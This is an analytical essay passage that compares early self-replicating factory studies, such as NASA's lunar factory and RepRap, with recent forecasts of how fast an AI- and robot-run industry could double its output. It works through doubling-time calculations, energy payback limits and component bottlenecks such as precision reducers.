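The LEGO robot completed Phase A, in which a robot builds a copy from ready-made parts and the copy builds another, on a toy scale 23 years after the team proposed the demonstration. The team had also wanted the robot to copy software, but its procedure has no step for this, so the controller modules presumably came with their programs installed.

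Phase B also requires making useful products. Smith and colleagues' robots partly meet this requirement, since they built a robot and then a beam. But a person fed in every module, and the second robot did not build a third.

Nobody has reached Phase C, in which the robots get only bars, sheets and ingots. RepRap does a small part of what Phase C requires, because it turns simple stock into finished parts with little human attention. The second version of RepRap typically ran for several hundred hours without a fault, long enough to print the plastic for several copies, though the LMF's machines were supposed to run all year. People and the rest of industry provide RepRap's remaining parts and all of its assembly.

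Phase D, which starts from ore and soil, has no robotic example at all. Industry does this only with a human workforce.

Without human help, machines have assembled a handful of prepared modules and made some of their own parts. No machine has achieved material closure unaided, or even made a full set of its own parts and then assembled them. A Foresight Institute essay attributes this to a gap in the designs, most of which either take complex subsystems as raw material or start from natural materials and become unmanageably complicated. It proposes an experiment between these extremes, which would test how close a 3D printer, a milling machine and a pair of remotely controlled arms come to copying themselves, and then improve the set from there. The Autofac is a paper design for much the same experiment.

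## What can these studies tell today's forecasts of robot-built industry?

No working example exists to measure, so forecasters have started using economic statistics and production figures to calculate how fast a robot-built industry would grow. AI prompted their interest, because if software could do any job a person can, robots could run the factories that build robots, and industry could grow without waiting for more workers.

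Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, estimate that such robots would at first take about a year to double in number. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about as fast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, find that robot production now doubles about every three years.

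| Forecast | What doubles | Doubling time | How they got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | robots and other machines, once AI does all the thinking | about 1 year in the main text, "a few years" in the appendix | value of capital against output; time for a robot to earn its cost |
| Binder | output of a fully automated economy | 9 months to 1.2 years if it reinvests everything | US input-output tables |
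| Denain and Rivière | yearly robot production today | about 3 years | production trend, 2022–2025 |

The three-year figure describes factories that people run, so it doesn't contradict the other two. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots help build robots. Their figure also matches the plain average of five rates, which range from six months for humanoid robots to about eight years for robotic arms. The humanoid rate comes from a base of only about 16,000 machines in 2025, which customers bought mostly for research or marketing.

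Davidson and Hadshar arrive at one year by two methods. Comparing the value of an economy's capital with the value of its yearly output gives about two years, which they lower to about one. Calculating how soon a humanoid robot earns back its cost gives about five months, which they raise to about one year. The unadjusted results differ almost fivefold, so the two methods agree largely because of the adjustments. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

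### Growth in a two-industry economy

Binder's method, which uses input-output analysis, is the most detailed. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. Combining those records with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out gives the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries can reproduce itself.

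A hypothetical economy has only a steel mill and a machine works, both run by robots. The mill needs half a ton of equipment for each ton of steel it makes a year. The works needs three-quarters of a ton of equipment for each ton of machinery it makes a year, and each ton of machinery takes a ton of steel. A tenth of all equipment wears out every year.

1. To make 100 tons of machinery a year, the works needs 75 tons of equipment and 100 tons of steel.
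2. The mill needs 50 tons of equipment to make that steel, so the economy has 125 tons of equipment in all.
3. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 12.5 tons a year.
4. The other 87.5 tons add to the stock, which therefore grows at 70% a year.

If new equipment starts work at once, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year. The doubling time depends on how much equipment it takes to make equipment. If the works needed 1.5 tons of equipment per ton of yearly output instead of 0.75, the economy would need 200 tons of equipment, only 80 tons a year would be left for growth, and doubling would take about 1.7 years.

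For many industries, the same bookkeeping is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists each industry's output and g is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the materials used, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment needed. Everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacement or growth. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate with nothing left over, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. In the example, that mix has 60% of the equipment in the works and 40% in the mill.

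Binder solves this equation for about 400 American industries in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He replaces workers with robots and computers, and counts these as equipment that the economy must also make. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of about four people. One computer server does the mental work of about 130. With plants running at the pace they could sustain in a national emergency, the economy doubles in about ten and a half months. The doubling time rises to about 14 months when he doubles the equipment that mines need, to allow for poorer ores and more expensive energy, and adds delays of six months for buildings and one month for other equipment. If every plant ran every hour of the week, the doubling time would be nine months.

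Cheap robots don't speed up industrial growth much, so a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast a whole industry will grow. Binder's robot would earn back its cost in six weeks, compared with five months for Davidson and Hadshar's. Yet the economy he forecasts still takes about a year to double, because the mills, power stations and buildings behind the robot take much longer to reproduce.

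Binder's figures assume that people consume nothing. An economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. The calculation also keeps the production methods of 2017, which suited expensive workers and cheap capital. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets industries choose methods that suit cheap labour, including some from as far back as 1947, and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Older factories used more workers and less equipment per ton, which leaves the economy less equipment to copy. The designers of lunar factories also turned to old methods, but to shorten the list of parts and materials rather than the doubling time.

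### Two figures of about a year

None of the three forecasters mentions the NASA study or Freitas and Merkle's book in the main text of their work, though a reader recommended the NASA chapter in the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*. Binder cites von Neumann for a 1945 paper on economic growth, not for his self-reproducing machine.

The forecasters therefore arrived at "about a year" without copying the NASA team. Their figure is very weak independent confirmation of the LMF's replication time, because the team assumed its year, while Binder calculated his. If the team had assumed six months or three years, the American tables would still give about a year, and the two figures would no longer agree.

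The two one-year figures also cover different lengths of time. The LMF's is a working year, and its machines would double in about 17 calendar months if they all built together. Binder's range is 9 to 14 months. The NASA team also assumed that every machine runs all year, which Binder assumes only for his fastest case, so the closest comparison is 17 months on the Moon with nine on Earth.

Binder's numbers provide a check on the NASA team's machine sizes, which the team did estimate from data. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting the inputs it buys. For machine shops, this is about 19 days. The NASA team's figures for the parts-making sector imply between 12 hours and 74 days. At 19 days, a sector making 100 tons a year would need about 5 tons of equipment, a quarter of the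 team's upper estimate. The comparison is loose because Binder counts dollars and the team counted kilograms, but it suggests that the parts-making sector could fit in the seed. It does not show whether that sector could make every part.

The inventor of the Autofac, the 50 kg machine shop, compared his figures with Binder's in a comment on the series. His starting estimate for a full-size shop with human workers was also about a year, but he and Binder both used the price of machinery to judge how much work it takes to make. If prices are a poor guide to how long robots would take, both estimates are too high or both are too low. Davidson and Hadshar's comparison of capital with output has the same weakness.

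### A seed and a working economy

The NASA team had to fit every process of an industrial economy into 100 tons. Binder and the others start with an economy that already has a maker for every part, so they can largely assume closure. In Binder's case, part of that assumption is treating the United States as if it had no foreign trade. This is reasonable if one reads his result as a statement about industry in general, since the world as a whole has no outside supplier.

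The Earth also has ores. To get its copper, a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 times its own mass of lunar soil, but only about twice its mass of the 0.5% ore that copper mines on Earth now dig. Binder expects the ore grade to fall to about 0.15% if the economy grows tenfold, and the factory would then need about seven times its mass of ore. Manufacturers could also use aluminium instead of copper in most wiring.

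Equipment also has a minimum size, which the input-output equation leaves out. In the equation, a 100-ton economy therefore grows as fast as a national one, but a real 100-ton economy could not include a steel mill and a chip plant of normal design. Binder writes that his growth rate applies even to an economy built from scratch. That is true of a large economy, but his calculation gives no reason to think that a small one could double in a year.

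For an economy that already has its factories and ores, the limits are labour, construction time and particular parts. All three forecasters assume that robots or willing workers are available. Construction time matters more as growth gets faster, because capital earns nothing while it waits. Binder illustrates this with a one-industry model:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate without any delay and L is the delay. Suppose a is 70% a year, which gives a doubling time of 12 months without delay. If a factory takes six months to build, its materials wait about three months on average, and the doubling time rises to 14 months. If it takes two years, the average wait is a year and the doubling time is about 19 months. According to Denain and Rivière, a car-sized factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China and usually takes two years or more in the West, so location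 could noticeably affect growth.

Denain and Rivière also compared the world's output of robot components with the number each robot needs. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for force. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, as it does now, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years. Denain and Rivière think that reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times under very strong demand, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking.

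Today's industry can make reducers, but not fast enough. In the NASA team's terms, it has qualitative closure for reducers but not throughput closure. The lunar designers would have treated reducers as "vitamins", parts shipped from Earth. An industry that has to supply itself can't import them, so it must build more reducer plants before it can build more robots.

A calculation with whole industries can easily miss such a part. Reducers are a tiny share of the output of a larger category of machinery, and the tables treat all products in that category as equally easy to expand. Closure by mass can hide a copper shortage in the same way. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips would hold back growth, Binder replied that chipmaking was too small a part of the equipment to matter much and that a larger sector could make up for long delivery times. But he accepted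 that one of his categories might hide a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that the difficulty might be limited to lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and that production of older types might be much easier to expand.

A small gap in automation limits growth much as a small gap in closure does. Jones and Tonetti, in an economic model of automation, treat every task as essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. A lunar factory with 95% closure and a fixed delivery of parts has the same limit. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, or four to five years at Binder's rate. After that, production could grow further only once machines could do the last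 task. Binder expects that they will be able to by then, but if the last tasks are the hardest to automate, as the last parts needed for full closure are the hardest to make, this is the weakest step in his reply.

### Does solar power limit the doubling time?

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that Davidson and Hadshar had overlooked energy. A solar panel's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to collect as much energy as was used to make it. A solar-powered factory can't equip its copy with panels faster than its own panels supply the energy to make them. The reader cited a review of published payback times and concluded that the doubling time could not fall below a certain minimum.

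The objection is sound, but the payback time is not itself the floor. If T is the payback time and the factory spends all its energy on new panels, its generating capacity P grows as

dP/dt = P / T.

Capacity then doubles in T × ln 2, or 0.69 T, because new panels help to make the next ones. The LMF gets the same gain when all its units build together. Growth is slower if panels wear out soon or the factory spends energy on anything else.

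Binder finds that today's solar power industry has a payback time of about 1.6 years, the longest of any industry he lists. Energy alone would therefore make the doubling time at least 13 months. His whole solar-powered economy doubles in about 17 months, so power accounts for most of that time. With today's mix of fuels, it would double in about seven months, but oil would run short within a few doublings, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

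The floor is therefore compatible with Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate of about a year, but it is hard to reconcile with their later figures. They expect the doubling time to fall to days or weeks as robots get easier to make, and they cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. A solar industry using present methods could not grow that fast.

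One reply to the objection was that fusion might outperform solar power. Another was that physics doesn't require a payback time of a year, since small plants such as duckweed run on sunlight and double in days. Duckweed shows that fast growth on sunlight is possible, but it makes soft tissue in water that already contains its nutrients and doesn't have to smelt metal.

Binder's answer in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more useful because he works out a design. Ordinary solar panels have glass and framing so that they can last 25 years outdoors. In an industry that doubles every few months, a panel has to last only long enough to replace itself, so he designs thin ones to last one year. Their energy payback time, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, falls to about 10 days. After adding the energy needed to make the factories and the time materials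 spend in transit, he finds that energy would allow a doubling time of between 10 days and a month.

That would require perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale. By Binder's figures, the build-out would exhaust the known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts of capacity. Starting from 18 terawatts, the smallest size he considers, it would reach that point in two and a half doublings, or less than three months at one doubling a month. Seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible. The search for substitutes would be much like the NASA team's search for a chemical plant that needed no platinum.

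Binder calculates that even if energy were free, the doubling time of his economy would fall only from seven months to about five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips, which have long supply chains, may be harder to speed up than power.

The LMF meets the solar limit by assumption, because the team sized its power supply for a one-year replication time. The solar canopy makes up 22 of the seed's 100 tons. If making it takes as much energy per kilogram as making the other machinery, it generates that much energy in about 80 days of sunlight. Solar panels on Earth take longer, partly because they are in the dark half the time and need glass to protect them from the weather.

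### How long after human-level AI?

The wait between AI reaching human level and manufacturing running without people would have three parts: development of robots and production lines that work without help, set-up of the first factories and a shift in the economy towards making machines, and growth to a useful size. The early studies give figures for all three, while today's forecasters concentrate on the last two.

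| Part of the wait | The NASA team's lunar factory | Automating today's industry |
|---|---|---|
| Development | about 20 years, according to the team's chart | the forecasters assume it is over |
| Set-up | 2 years | 6 months to 2 years or more per factory; about 4 years for electricity supply to double |
| Growth | 20–27 years to a million tons a year | about 1–2 years per doubling |

Binder explicitly assumes that researchers have already developed the AI and the robot workers. Denain and Rivière start from a sudden leap in what robots can do. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The analyses also leave out development, the part of the schedule on which the early studies did worst.

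There is good reason to expect better this time, because human-level AI would supply the machine intelligence that the NASA team's factory lacked. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that machines under human remote control have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. Fairly crude hardware can therefore do skilled work under intelligent control. This is strong evidence about control but weaker evidence about reliability, since a remote manipulator has a repair crew nearby and the LMF would not.

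Development also matters less when people can still help. The lunar factory had to work without people from the start, so it needed all four of the team's demonstration phases before launch. An ordinary factory can automate one job at a time while workers do the rest. Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots replace them. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

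The threefold gain looks too high. Binder measures a similar gap differently, by output per unit of all inputs, and reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He credits AI with closing only a third of that gap, because the rest comes from location, pricing and errors in the data. A few years of AI-directed work would still help, but the gain would probably be much less than tenfold.

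Set-up is long because today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal to switch to its fastest growth at once, as Binder explains in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the two-industry economy, suppose that 100 of the 125 tons of equipment are in the mill and 25 are in the works. The works can then make only 33 tons of machinery a year instead of 100, while most of the mill stands idle. If all the new machinery goes to the works, the economy takes about 16 months to reach the right mix and ends up about half a year behind one that started with it.

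The real economy is much further from the right mix, and it must keep feeding and housing people. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, so two doublings would take six years instead of about two at the steady rate. The war economies that Denain and Rivière examined also took time to build up. During the Second World War, American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing to a full industry, even with massive government funding.

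Binder calls a few years of such delay "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting when an industrial explosion will happen. But governments would have to plan around the wait after human-level AI, and those few years make up most of that wait.

Denain and Rivière provide the best basis for estimating growth. They think that if robots became very useful at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. American manufacturing employs roughly 12.5 million people. If one robot working round the clock replaces four of them, as Binder assumes, about 3 million robots would be enough to replace the whole workforce. On the cautious figures, the total number built would pass 3 million during the fourth year after robots became very useful, though every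 robot would have to go to an American factory. World manufacturing employs several hundred million people, so replacing them all would take about five more doublings of the total built.

Binder is more optimistic and expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years, partly because he includes robots that help build robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out. The forecasts also differ because his industry-wide averages cannot show the reducers. For the first few years the component count is probably the better guide, because plants that haven't been built can't make reducers, however much money investors offer. After that, robot labour should matter more and more, and forecasters will learn very little from the production trends of the 2020s.

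Unlike the NASA team, Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as the industry grows. In many industries, costs fall by half after every few doublings of production. If a robot takes half as much work to make, a given number of robots can double in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the first three take a year each, the next three take a year and a half in total, and the three after that take nine months. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would then take about six years, compared with 30 at a constant rate. Davidson and Hadshar consider an increase of that size, from about 100,000 humanoid robots to the 100 trillion that they think 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power. But the six-year estimate holds only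 if mines, power stations and buildings get easier to make as fast as robots do, and they warn that any type of equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.
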